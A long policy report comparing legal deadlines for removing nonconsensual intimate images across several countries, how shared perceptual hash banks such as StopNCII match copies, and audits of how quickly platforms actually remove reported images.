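The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has no special procedure for intimate images, but Article 16 requires every host to accept electronic notices from anyone about any kind of illegal content. The sender explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location (usually a web address), and confirms that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate. They also give their name and email address, unless they are reporting sexual abuse of a child.

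Hosts in the EU are not liable for illegal content that they don't know about, but a notice under Article 16 can give them that knowledge. If the notice would allow a careful host to recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing and must remove the content "expeditiously" to keep its protection from liability. The host must also confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and tell the sender what it decided. In the United States, the duty to tell victims the decision appears only in FTC guidance.

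The DSA does not define "expeditiously" in hours. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also reduce the risks their services create. The DSA mentions fast removal of "cyber violence" as one possible measure, again without a deadline. A flexible standard lets a platform remove a fake nude of a teacher within minutes but take longer, perhaps two days, over a disputed news photo. But Elena would not know on which day the network had broken the law, and a regulator would have to argue about it.

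The content also has to be illegal, and the DSA leaves it to other EU laws and the member states to define what is. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalize the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027. Until then, the strength of a notice may depend on where the victim lives.

#### Australia, India and South Korea

In Australia, a victim can complain directly to the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, without first contacting the platform. If the Commissioner is satisfied that the person did not consent, she can send a removal notice, and the platform has 24 hours to comply. Australia's definition of an intimate image is wider than the American one. It includes images of private parts covered by underwear, and images of a person without religious or cultural clothing that they always wear in public.

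Because the regulator is involved, the platform does not have to decide whether to believe the complaint, which is the hardest part of the decision. It also means that the 24-hour deadline excludes the time the Commissioner needs to investigate. If a complaint made on Friday evening leads to a notice on Monday, the weekend does not count towards the deadline.

India has the shortest limit. Since February 2026, its rules for online intermediaries have given hosts two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including "artificially morphed images". Hosts have three hours, down from 36, to act on orders from courts and the government. A host that misses the deadline risks losing its immunity for what users post, the same kind of threat that makes hosts obey copyright notices.

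Under the Indian rule, the content need only be "prima facie" of the listed kind, meaning that it looks that way at first sight. The person shown, or someone acting for her, has to complain, but the host does not have to investigate whether she once consented. A company with moderators on duty all night can therefore decide within two hours, but a small forum with two volunteers would have to automate its response or give up on complying.

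South Korean law requires hosts to delete illegal sexual recordings and deepfakes "without delay" after a report. A host that can't decide whether the material is illegal can block it provisionally and ask the state's content review body for a decision. This gives the victim the most urgent part of the remedy immediately, without forcing the host to rush a difficult decision.

### How the wording moves the clock

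In the United States, the 48 hours begin when the platform receives a "valid" request, but lawyers disagree about what makes a request valid. ZwillGen describes two reasonable readings. Under the first, a request is valid as soon as it contains the four required elements, so the platform must act whether or not it has verified the claim. Under the second, a request is valid only if the image really is a nonconsensual intimate image, so the platform must make at least some assessment before it has a duty to remove the image.

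The first reading protects victims better and is easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether a request was complete. The immunity clause supports the second reading, since it refers to circumstances that make unlawful publication apparent, and someone has to assess those circumstances. However, even under the second reading, the time limit keeps running during the assessment. If the image turns out to be covered, the request was valid when it arrived, and a platform that took three days to assess it has missed the deadline.

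Identity checks raise the same problem. An audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues found that the platform's nudity form required an official ID. The Act requires a signature and contact details but no ID, so a platform that won't start the 48-hour period without one adds a condition that is not in the Act. The platform may still have a good reason to ask, because strangers can file false requests. The safest practice would be to ask for more evidence while the 48 hours are running.

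The UK rule deals with doubtful claims more openly. According to the government's memorandum, the duty does not apply if the company considers that the content is not an intimate image shared without consent, or that the report did not come from the person shown or their representative. This protects users against false reports, but it also gives a careless company an easy excuse, since the test is what the company considers. The rule's effect will depend largely on how closely Ofcom examines such decisions.

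ZwillGen mentions removal requests from people who say they consented to publication but later withdrew that consent, or that the publisher went beyond what they had agreed to. The American text does not make clear whether such requests qualify. The question matters less in Australia, where a person can send the regulator an objection to an intimate image even if they once consented to its posting.

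The US Act covers "known identical copies", while the UK duty extends to content that is "the same, or substantially the same". If someone crops Elena's picture or adds a caption, the result is no longer identical in the ordinary sense of the word. An American platform could therefore wait for a new request before removing it, but a British platform could not if the change was minor. Neither phrase covers a new fake made from the same portrait.

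#### One image under three laws

Suppose that Elena first complains at eight on Thursday evening. She has seen only a screenshot, so she cannot give a link, and the moderators cannot find the post. She completes her request by sending the link at nine on Friday morning. By then, another user has posted a cropped copy on the same network. In the third column, she also complains to the Australian regulator, which sends the network a removal notice at ten on Monday morning. The UK column assumes that the duty is in force.

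| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Friday, 9 a.m. | Friday, 9 a.m. | Monday, 10 a.m. |
| Latest lawful removal | Sunday, 9 a.m. | Sunday, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, 10 a.m. |
| Time since the original upload | 132 hours | 132 hours | 181 hours |
| Cropped copy | Probably needs a new request | Covered if substantially the same | Covered if the notice identifies it |

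The 24-hour law produces the latest of the three deadlines, but only because of the hypothetical weekend delay. If the regulator acted within an hour, the same law would produce the earliest deadline. Ranking countries by the number of hours in their laws is therefore misleading.

Under the Indian rule, the network would have had to act by 11 a.m. on Friday. The picture would still have been online for 86 hours, because 84 had passed before Elena could send a complete complaint. A form that helped her locate the post from a screenshot could have saved up to 13 hours. Reducing the limit from 48 hours to two would save at most 46 hours.

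### What happened in Germany and France

Germany tried a 24-hour limit several years before the current laws. From 2018, its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks with at least two million registered users in the country to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful content generally within seven days. They could take longer than seven days if the decision depended on disputed facts or if they referred the case to an independent body. The law dealt mainly with hate speech and threats, but its list of offenses also included violations of intimate privacy through photographs.

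Critics predicted that networks would delete nearly everything that users reported. The companies' own reports for the first half of 2018 do not show this:

| Network | Items reported | Share removed | Share of removals made within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% | 76% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27% | 93% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 11% | 98% |

The figures suggest that large companies can decide most cases within a day and still reject most complaints, but they do not measure how many decisions were right. A network that removed one item in five could still have deleted thousands of lawful posts. The companies also checked content against their own rules, which are often stricter than German law, so the effect of the deadline is hard to isolate.

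The complaint form strongly affects how many complaints a platform receives. Facebook received less than 1% as many complaints as Twitter, which critics blamed on a separate NetzDG form that was hard to find. In 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for a report that left out many complaints. A company's response times cover only complaints made through its form, so fast times are little help if most victims never reach the form.

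Germany could fine companies up to €50 million, but the fines were meant for failures in a company's complaint system, not for single wrong decisions. This probably reduced the pressure to delete in doubtful cases. In 2024, the DSA replaced the German deadlines with a vaguer EU standard.

France's parliament adopted a harsher law in May 2020, usually called the Avia law after its sponsor, Laetitia Avia. It would have given platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech and some sexual content after any user reported it. Each failure could have cost €250,000. A second rule would have given hosts and publishers one hour to remove terrorist material or child abuse images when the authorities demanded it.

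The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down both rules in June 2020. It objected that the 24-hour rule made platforms assess every report without a judge, however many there were and however difficult the legal question, and it considered the deadline particularly short. The penalty also applied from the first failure, and the law did not clearly excuse honest mistakes. Together, these features would encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, lawful or not. The Council rejected the one-hour rule because the authorities alone decided what was illegal, and hosts had to comply before they could obtain a court ruling.

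The decision does not ban short deadlines. In 2022 the Council accepted a one-hour limit for terrorist content under an EU regulation because hosts could quickly challenge an order in court. Intimate images are also a narrower category than hate speech, and a moderator can usually see at a glance whether a picture shows a naked person, but can't see whether that person consented.

The US Act shares some of the features the Council objected to. A private company decides without a judge, the deadline is short, and the penalty can apply to a single failure. Congress softened this by penalizing only unreasonable failures, but it also protected platforms that remove too much. The UK duty is closer to the German model because it concerns the quality of the process. Neither precedent provides evidence about a limit as short as India's, since the German figures show only how many removals took less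 than a day.

A law could also set separate deadlines for hiding an image and for deciding whether it should stay hidden. South Korea's provisional blocking is similar. Elena needs the picture hidden within the hour, but she loses little if a moderator then takes three days to decide whether the uploader has a defense. Hiding a lawful photo for three days usually harms a falsely accused uploader less than deleting it permanently, though a journalist with an urgent story might disagree.

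## Matching copies with shared image hashes

After one host removes Elena's picture, someone who saved it can still post it on another. Hash matching can spare her some of the work of finding and reporting such copies, because hosts can check uploads against a shared bank of hashes of known images. The hosts share the hashes but not the pictures.

### Exact and approximate matches

A cryptographic hash identifies a file exactly. MD5, one of the oldest still in wide use, turns a file of any size into 128 bits, and changing a single pixel changes about half of them. Two files with the same MD5 hash are almost certainly identical. But resizing a picture, or just saving it again at a different quality, produces a completely different hash.

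A perceptual hash is computed from a picture's appearance, so similar pictures get similar hashes. *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*, a guide from the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy, describes PhotoDNA as a well-known algorithm of this type. Facebook's open-source PDQ is another. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* classes both as "syntactic" because they compare visual structure. Machine-learning methods that analyze what an image depicts need more computing power.

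The documentation of a PDQ program on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, sets out the calculation:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Discard the colors and keep only the brightness.
3. Blur the result and reduce it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes. Keep the 256 numbers (16 by 16) that give the strength of the broadest patterns.
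5. Find the median of the 256 numbers. Write a 1 for every number above it and a 0 for the rest.

The result is a 256-bit hash. The program also computes a quality score, which is low for images with few features, such as a photo of a blank wall. A host can ignore the hashes of such images because they are of little use for telling images apart.

The host compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their hashes, a number called the Hamming distance. PDQ's specification recommends treating a distance of 31 or less as a match, so up to 12% of the bits may differ.

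This threshold is strict. Half of the bits in every hash are ones, so the hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places on average. If the bits were random, the standard deviation would be 8, which puts the threshold 12 standard deviations below the average, and a match by chance would almost never happen. Real pictures are not random, though, and false matches are most likely among pictures that share a layout, such as portraits with a centered face against a plain wall.

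Suppose that Elena has hashed the fake that her former colleague posted. The distances below are invented to show how the comparison works:

| New upload | What differs from the hashed picture | Differing bits | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same picture at half the size | Fine detail, most of which PDQ discards anyway | 8 | Yes |
| The same picture with a quarter cut off one side | The position and scale of everything that remains | 74 | No |
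| A new fake of Elena in a different room and pose | The whole arrangement of light and dark | 126 | No |

Cropping an image can prevent a match because PDQ stretches the remaining part over the same 64-by-64 grid, which moves every feature. Trimming only a thin strip might leave enough bits of the hash unchanged for a match.

The new fake doesn't match because the hash records where the broad light and dark areas of a picture lie, not who is in it. The details that make Elena's face recognizable mostly disappear when the picture is shrunk. Two strangers in the same pose against the same wall could have closer hashes than two different pictures of her. Finding new images of the same person would require face matching, a different technology.

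A second fake made from the same portrait may be an exception. A nudifier that changes only the clothing keeps the pose, background and lighting, so the second fake's hash could fall within 31 bits of the first's. A fake's hash might also match the unaltered portrait on the school's website. Nobody appears to have measured how often either happens.

### Edits and deliberate evasion

Perceptual hashing is widely used but has had little public testing. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), McKeown and Buchanan tested PDQ, Apple's NeuralHash and other algorithms on a million images and seven kinds of edit, and noted that they had found few earlier evaluations.

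For hashes that use a cosine transform, mirroring is the worst of the common edits. Flipping a picture from left to right reverses the sign of half the wave patterns. About half the bits then change, so the copy's hash differs from the original's as much as an unrelated image's would. A host can solve this by also checking the hash of each upload's mirror image. Heavy crops are harder to handle because a picture can be cropped in so many ways.

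Researchers disagree about how well the algorithms withstand a deliberate attack. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye conclude in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) that an attacker can evade current perceptual hashes without knowing how the detection system works, and that there is no simple fix. Longer hashes would make the attack harder, but would also make it easier to reconstruct some of the picture from its hash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash and found "notable robustness" against such attacks, contrary to many earlier studies. It attributes this partly to random variation in how the hashes are generated.

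This disagreement matters less to Elena because the former colleague does not need a sophisticated attack. Cropping the picture may be enough to avoid a match, and the colleague can always use the nudifier to make another. Matching is most useful against people who repost a file without changing it. They may be the majority, but there seems to be no published measurement of how many copies are edited.

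### Opening a StopNCII case

The main hash bank for adults is StopNCII.org, which the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta and launched in late 2021. SWGfL's Revenge Porn Helpline runs it. Adults anywhere can use it for free if the image shows them nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act and they were at least 18 when it was taken. According to the service's *FAQ*, this includes deepfakes. It also includes pictures in underwear, which the US TAKE IT DOWN Act probably does not cover.

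Elena would answer a few questions and select the file on her phone. Her browser computes the hash on the phone, using PDQ or PhotoDNA for a photo, and sends only the hash to StopNCII. As *How StopNCII.org Works* explains, she then gets a case number and a PIN, which let her check or withdraw the case. StopNCII cannot recover either if she loses it. She can submit up to 20 hashes at a time, and any later images need a new case.

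StopNCII stores very little about a complainant. It does not keep her name, and giving an email address is optional. This matters to someone who would have to reveal her street address in a copyright notice. But if she gives no email address, StopNCII cannot ask her a question or tell her that something went wrong.

Participating companies receive the hash and compare it with the images on their services. When a company finds a match, it checks whether the post violates its own policy, so a match does not guarantee removal and two companies can treat the same picture differently. Elena may have to wait three to five days for the case page to show any updates. Even if she withdraws the case, companies that already have the hash may continue to act on it.

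The FAQ advises people whose images are already online to report them to the platforms first and then add them to StopNCII for future protection. Elena should save a copy of the image before she reports the post, because the tool needs the file and the platform may delete the post. She can use a screenshot if she crops out everything around the picture but none of the picture itself.

People who were under 18 when the image was taken, including those who are now adults, need a different service. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs Take It Down for them. It is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the FTC's complaint site. According to NCMEC (2026), users select the image on their own device, and participating platforms receive only the hash. People in any country can use the service without giving any personal information. NCMEC's *Participating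 Online Platforms* lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, OnlyFans and Pornhub among the participants in 2024. They had agreed to scan only the public or unencrypted parts of their services.

### Which companies use the hash bank

In November 2024, UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse* (2024) listed these partners:

- social media: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Reddit and Snap
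- adult sites: OnlyFans, Pornhub and RedGIFs
- search: Microsoft Bing
- others: Niantic, Playhouse, Bitly and Resolver

Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit joined StopNCII in 2025. X, Telegram, Discord and nudifiers are not among those three companies or on the 2024 list. Elena's forum would probably not take part either. StopNCII therefore works best on large services that already employ moderators.

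The public list may omit some companies that use the hashes. The *Programme Partners* page lists organizations that join the full programme, but companies can also access the hash bank through firms that sell moderation software. Google announced in September 2025 that it would adopt the hashes for its search engine without immediately joining the official list. A spokesperson said the company was still testing the technology and expected to start "over the next few months", according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). The article also reports criticism that Google was slow to act, since TikTok had joined in December 2022.

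Search engines can remove pictures from their results even when the sites hosting them ignore every complaint. If Google's matching works as planned, a copy of Elena's picture on the forum could disappear from search results without a request from her. Text in the results that names her might remain.

### Two million hashes and an unknown number of removals

UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that StopNCII was protecting two million images in November 2025, 97% more than a year earlier. It had supported over 785,000 cases, which works out to about two and a half images per case.

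These figures show that many people use the tool, but not how many images it has stopped. An image counts as protected once its hash is in the bank, even if nobody ever tries to post it. Many users come because someone has threatened them, and the total does not show how many of those threats were carried out. The operator does not appear to publish the number of matches, the share that partners removed after review, or how long the reviews took.

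According to the service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, the Revenge Porn Helpline has removed over 300,000 images, with a success rate above 90%. These figures describe the helpline's own removal work, though readers can easily mistake them for results of hash matching.

Hash-matching services can publish match counts. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child abuse images, started testing a hash-checking service for smaller companies in July 2025. By the end of the year, the service had checked more than 12.5 million files and found over 16,000 matches with known abuse material, or about one per 780 files, according to IWF's *How We Work With Companies*. The rate for intimate images of adults could be very different, but StopNCII's partners could also report how many files they check and how many matches they find.

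It is hard to judge from the available evidence how much a victim gains by opening a case. The hash-matching tool takes a few minutes to use and creates little risk, so it is worth using even if the chance of a match is small. Governments that want to make matching compulsory should expect better evidence.

### Videos, private messages and missing files

StopNCII uses MD5 for videos, so it can find only exact copies. Hosts usually convert videos when users upload them. A victim who downloads a video of herself from a website may therefore get a different file from the one the perpetrator has, and hashing it would not stop the perpetrator from uploading the original elsewhere. Cutting off the first second of a video also prevents a match. The FAQ recommends hashing a few screenshots along with the video, but this mainly helps catch the thumbnail.

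Better video hashes exist, but companies use incompatible formats. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights child sexual abuse online, reports that 15 of its members used Thorn's Safer Hash in 2025, 12 used Google's CSAI Match and 10 used PhotoDNA for Video. Thirteen had no video hashing, down from 17 in 2024. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project to solve this incompatibility for child abuse videos. Under the project, NCMEC and its partners had computed new hashes for more than 784,000 known videos by the end of 2025.

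StopNCII could not run a similar project because it has never had the videos. Not having the files protects victims' privacy, but it also prevents the operator from upgrading old hashes. If a better algorithm replaces PDQ, victims will have to hash their images again, but the FAQ tells them they may delete the file once the hash exists.

StopNCII works only on public-facing services, so it mostly can't reach private messages. Its FAQ explains that most messaging platforms use encryption, which prevents this kind of matching. Elena's former colleagues could therefore pass the picture around in a group chat for months. Checking each image on the sender's phone before encryption would avoid this problem, but it would also create a surveillance tool. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues warn in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) that whoever controls such a system could spread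 manipulated images to flag the people who download them.

Some victims have no file to hash. They may have seen the image only on someone else's phone, or know about it only from a threat. People who were filmed secretly may never have had a copy. Even if someone else has the file, that person can't open a case for them, because StopNCII accepts submissions only from the person shown.

### Wrong matches and false submissions

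A perceptual hash can match the wrong picture. Suppose a large host checks 100 million uploads a day against StopNCII's two million hashes, making 200 trillion comparisons. If one comparison in a trillion produced a false match, the host would wrongly flag 200 pictures a day. Human moderators could review that many, but an automatic system would delete the posts and close the accounts by mistake.

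StopNCII cannot detect false submissions, because nobody there sees the pictures to check whether a hash comes from an intimate image of the person who submits it. Someone could hash a newspaper's photo of a politician to try to get it removed from social media. Review by the partner should prevent this, because a moderator can see that the photo is not intimate.

Review works much less well for lawful pornography. A rival or former partner could submit hashes of pictures that a performer sells on an adult site. The moderator would then see a nude picture that matches an entry in a bank of nonconsensual images, and nothing in the picture would show that the performer published it herself. The adult site may know who uploaded it and may have verified her identity, but a social network where she advertises probably lacks that information. Neither StopNCII nor its partners seem to have published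 figures on false submissions, so it is unclear whether this is common.

An outsider could also try to learn about an image from its hash. Struppek and colleagues found that NeuralHash values reveal something about an image's general content, but in the 2024 tests PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash resisted attempts to reconstruct the picture. Even if reconstruction worked fairly well, a 256-bit hash could not hold a recognizable portrait, so the risk to a victim seems small.

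A more practical danger is that a perpetrator who still has the picture could compute its hash and look for it in a stolen hash bank. A match would reveal that the victim had asked for help, and the perpetrator could then edit the picture until it no longer matched.

### The UK makes matching an expectation

In May 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) says services should use a database at least as good as StopNCII's, which it calls the leading one. The measure is part of a code of practice and took effect on 30 September. A company may choose another method, but must then prove that its systems are equally effective (Ofcom, 2026). Fines for breaking the underlying legal duties can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

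Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies to services where users can share images and where the risk of intimate image abuse is high, if they also meet one of three conditions:

- their main purpose is pornography
- they have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- they store and share files

The measure covers large services even if their risk is only medium, and a parallel measure applies to large general search engines. It would not cover the forum in Elena's case if the forum is small and mainly hosts discussions, however bad its record.

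Services must check existing public content within a reasonable time, and new content before other users can see it or as soon as possible afterwards. They do not have to check private messages, although Ofcom names instant messaging as one of the two sectors with a particularly high risk.

The code deals with false submissions by separating verified hashes from unverified ones. A hash is verified if someone determined, when adding it to the database, that it came from an illegal intimate image. StopNCII's hashes are unverified, because nobody sees the images. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the service must review the content. If the hash proves reliable, the service may remove later matches automatically.

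This is a sensible compromise, because a false submission should fail at its first match and a genuine one needs only one review per service. But if a moderator wrongly accepts the hash of a performer's lawful picture in that first review, the service could delete every later copy without anyone looking at it.

Services must also take reasonable steps to get wrong hashes removed from the database. When a perceptual match turns out to be a lawful picture, this duty applies only if the two hashes are identical. Without this condition, Elena could lose her protection against the fake. If the fake's hash also matched her clothed portrait at a distance of 20 bits, a moderator would correctly decide that the portrait is harmless, and the service would then have to try to get the fake's hash removed.

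Ofcom lets each service choose its own threshold but asks it to balance precision, the share of flagged images that really are copies, against recall, the share of all copies that the system finds. A threshold above 31 would find more cropped copies of Elena's picture but would also flag more innocent images. Services must record how they chose the balance and review it at least every six months. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review when a service aims for high recall or uses unverified hashes. It also suggests examining images that the system missed, such as those users reported. If Ofcom published the results, they would be the first good evidence of how many copies hash matching finds.

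Ofcom began enforcement quickly. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it did not name, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII's hashes, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. A block stops people in the UK from seeing a British victim's picture, but the picture remains visible in other countries, and she can no longer easily check whether it is there or save a copy to hash.

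### A register of verified images

The UK's planned register of intimate images would be an official list of hashes. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Owen proposed in the House of Lords in March 2026 requiring the government to set up a register of verified hashes within 12 months, with its own regulator. The government accepted a weaker version. According to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, ministers must designate an organization, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies information about nonconsensual images. After an evaluation, ministers may also require companies to share hashes with the register.

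SWGfL's *Government Includes NCII Register in the Crime and Policing Bill Amendments* welcomes the register. The charity has an interest in the plan, since it would be an obvious candidate to run the register and already works with Ofcom on the hash-matching measure. It still says that important questions remain about governance, enforcement and how to treat sites that refuse to comply.

Verification would partly solve the problem of false submissions and let hosts remove copies faster. But someone would have to look at each picture and decide whether the person in it consented. Many victims may choose StopNCII because no stranger sees their images, and a register that required them to submit the pictures would lose this advantage.

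The register could avoid much of this conflict by taking hashes from hosts that have already removed an image after a complaint. A moderator at the social network saw Elena's picture before deleting it on Saturday. If the network sent the hash to the register, other participating sites could block the picture without asking her for anything more. The moderator's decision would in effect apply to all of those sites, so the uploader would need a way to get a mistaken hash removed from both the register and the network.

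## How fast platforms respond, and what speed achieves

A 48-hour limit or a shared hash helps Elena only if hosts act on it, and outsiders can rarely see whether they do because the companies hold nearly all the data on response times. Researchers have worked around this by sending test complaints and timing the responses, and by analyzing removal records that the EU requires platforms to publish.

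### Fifty test images on X

In a 2024 audit by Qiwei and colleagues, X removed every image reported under copyright law but none reported as nonconsensual nudity. To avoid posting pictures of real victims, the researchers generated nude portraits of five women who do not exist. They then used facial recognition software and reverse image searches to check that none of the faces resembled a real person.

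The researchers opened ten new accounts and posted all five portraits from each over two days, making 50 posts. The only text in the posts was the hashtags #porn, #hot and #xxx. The researchers then waited more than a week to give X time to find the pictures without a complaint. Writing as the women in the portraits, they reported the posts of five accounts as nonconsensual nudity and, a week later, those of the other five as copyright infringement. The nudity reports began "This is a photo of me" and the copyright reports began "I own the copyright to this photo". Both said that the sender did not consent and wanted the picture removed immediately.

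| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as nonconsensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Time from posting to report | 17 to 19 days | 10 to 12 days |
| Removed within 21 days of the report | 25 | 0 |
| Time from report to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, mean 20.3 | None removed |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Accounts suspended | All five, temporarily | None |

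X seems to have handled the copyright notices in batches, because all the copies of one portrait disappeared within minutes of each other. The 25 removals may therefore reflect only about five separate decisions. Even so, a split of five out of five against none out of five would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so X clearly treated the two kinds of report differently.

The reason is less clear. The researchers had to use different forms, and their copyright notices were more detailed, so a more detailed nudity report might have done better. A real victim might also have had more success, because the nudity form asks for an official ID, which an invented woman does not have. But X did not respond to the nudity reports at all, even to ask for more evidence.

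The posts also differed from a typical case of abuse. X allows consensual pornography, and a moderator who looked at a post tagged #porn had only the complaint to suggest that anything was wrong. X may also prioritize widely seen posts, and half of these had seven views or fewer after three weeks. The audit used only portraits of young white women, so it could not test whether X treats other victims worse, and it covered only one platform.

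### X since 2024

The audit was scheduled for publication at a conference in October 2026, but its data are from 2024, before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. X has since added an option to report a picture under the Act, and it now generates such pictures through Grok as well as hosting them. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit since the Act's removal rules took effect in May 2026. In November, Fontana and colleagues still cited the original as evidence of how X handles reports.

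Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, quotes the lead author's conclusion that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." If that is right, reports under the Act should now work about as well as copyright notices did. But the legal pressure is different, because a copyright owner can sue X for damages, while a victim whose request X ignores can only complain to the FTC, which may not act.

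Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who studies AI-generated abuse images, told the news site Indicator that she expects the FTC to impose few consequences on platforms close to the Trump administration, X in particular, whether or not they comply. A second audit could test this prediction in a few weeks with a few dozen images.

### Finding the form and getting an answer

Indicator examined the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 May and the legal deadline of 19 May 2026. By the deadline, it had found a way to report a synthetic intimate image on all of them except Apple's App Store. For five of the 16, including the App Store, it found no reporting link that worked without logging in, although two of the five said they would open one on the day of the deadline.

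The forms can be hard to find. Bluesky puts deepfakes under "Adult content". Indicator could not find a dedicated option in the TikTok app, although TikTok has an online form. The closest option on Snapchat was "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which does not fit Elena's case because she never took any. Victims who use a search engine instead may first see advertisements for paid removal services, some of which don't specialize in this kind of abuse.

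Indicator did not test whether the forms lead to removal. Meta told Indicator that it had been complying for several months, but outsiders cannot confirm that just because a form exists.

*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. None of the seven gave a clear timeline for a decision or a way to ask follow-up questions. Meta promised a review "as quickly as possible", and X promised a notification after "a few days". Most of this research predates the deadline, so some of the wording may have improved since. Snapchat asked victims to report both inside the app and through a web form. Reddit did not accept screenshots as evidence from people without an account, which is a problem for someone who knows of a post only from a friend's screenshot.

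Few independent figures exist on how often platforms answer complaints. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which more than half of the people who had reported intimate image abuse never heard back from the platform. About 41% had reported content more than three times to try to get a response. People who seek help from a charity may have had worse experiences than most, and the study predates the current laws. But it covers unanswered complaints, which company statistics usually leave out.

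Helplines and regulators could fill part of this gap. The Revenge Porn Helpline's success rate of more than 90% does not measure how long the removals took. The FTC receives complaints only from victims whose 48 hours have passed, so its records will include the platforms' failures but not the requests they handled on time.

### Snapchat's median of one minute

The companies' own numbers look far better. According to Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026), Snapchat users filed 22.1 million reports inside the app between July and December 2025. Snap took action 6.9 million times in response, and the median time from report to action was about one minute. The median was also one minute for sexual content, which accounted for 4.2 million of these actions.

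These figures are plausible for a company that automates much of its moderation, but a victim can learn little from them about her own chances of getting content removed. The median covers only the reports on which Snap acted, and a platform can lower such a median by rejecting difficult cases. X's median for the 50 reports in the audit would be about 22 hours if calculated the same way, because the 25 nudity reports that X ignored have no removal time to include.

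Snap's count also leaves out reports made by email or through its support site. Snap puts these at less than 1% of the total, but people without an account have to use such routes. Snap does not list intimate images separately either, so a report of a fake nude of a teacher might be counted among 8.2 million reports about sexual content. Most of those probably concern ordinary pornography, which a filter can recognize without knowing whether anyone consented.

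### How long illegal posts stay online

The one-minute median measures the time from notice to removal. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how long people could see illegal posts. It uses the DSA Transparency Database, a public EU register in which platforms record their moderation decisions. Each record contains the dates of the post and the decision, which give the time from posting to removal. The researchers used all the 2024 records in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason. They excluded X because its data looked suspicious.

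They then fitted a simple survival formula to each platform's records:

P(t) = exp(−t/τ)

Here P(t) is the share of posts still online t days after posting, and τ (tau) is the mean time to removal. For TikTok, τ is 6 days, so P(2) = exp(−2/6), or about 72%, and P(6) = exp(−1), or about 37%. Half of the posts are gone after 4.2 days, which is shorter than the mean because some posts stay online much longer than the rest.

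The last two columns of this table apply the formula to the other platforms:

| Platform | Records | Mean time to removal (τ) | Still online after 2 days | Still online after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 72% | 1% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 94% | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 98% | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 99% | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 99% | 90% |

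The formula treats a post's risk of removal as the same every day, about 15% on TikTok. This fits the records fairly well at first, but posts that survive the early period tend to stay up longer than predicted, so Truong and colleagues call their estimates optimistic. Another reason to think the estimates are optimistic is that the database contains only posts that a platform eventually acted on. Such data would not include the 25 pictures that X left online in the audit.

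The ranking of the platforms is much less reliable, because the database measures delay from when the content was posted, not when someone complained. If someone complains in 2024 about a video from 2018 and YouTube removes it the same afternoon, the database records a delay of six years. About 92% of the YouTube records concern copyright, and many of those probably involve old videos that the copyright owners had only just noticed. For privacy violations on YouTube, the estimated mean delay was 2,362 days, or about six and a half years.

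Platforms also decide for themselves which content to label as illegal. In more than 99% of all their decisions, they cite a breach of their own rules instead, because that doesn't require a legal assessment. If Elena's social network removed the fake under its nudity policy, her case would not be in the sample.

Only TikTok's records allow a separate estimate for nonconsensual intimate images. Based on 12,271 records, the mean delay was 6 days, the same as for all illegal content on TikTok. The mean was one day for child endangerment and 54 days for fraud. By the formula, 72% of the intimate images would still have been online after 48 hours, even though TikTok had the shortest delays of the five platforms.

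### What speed achieves in a simulation

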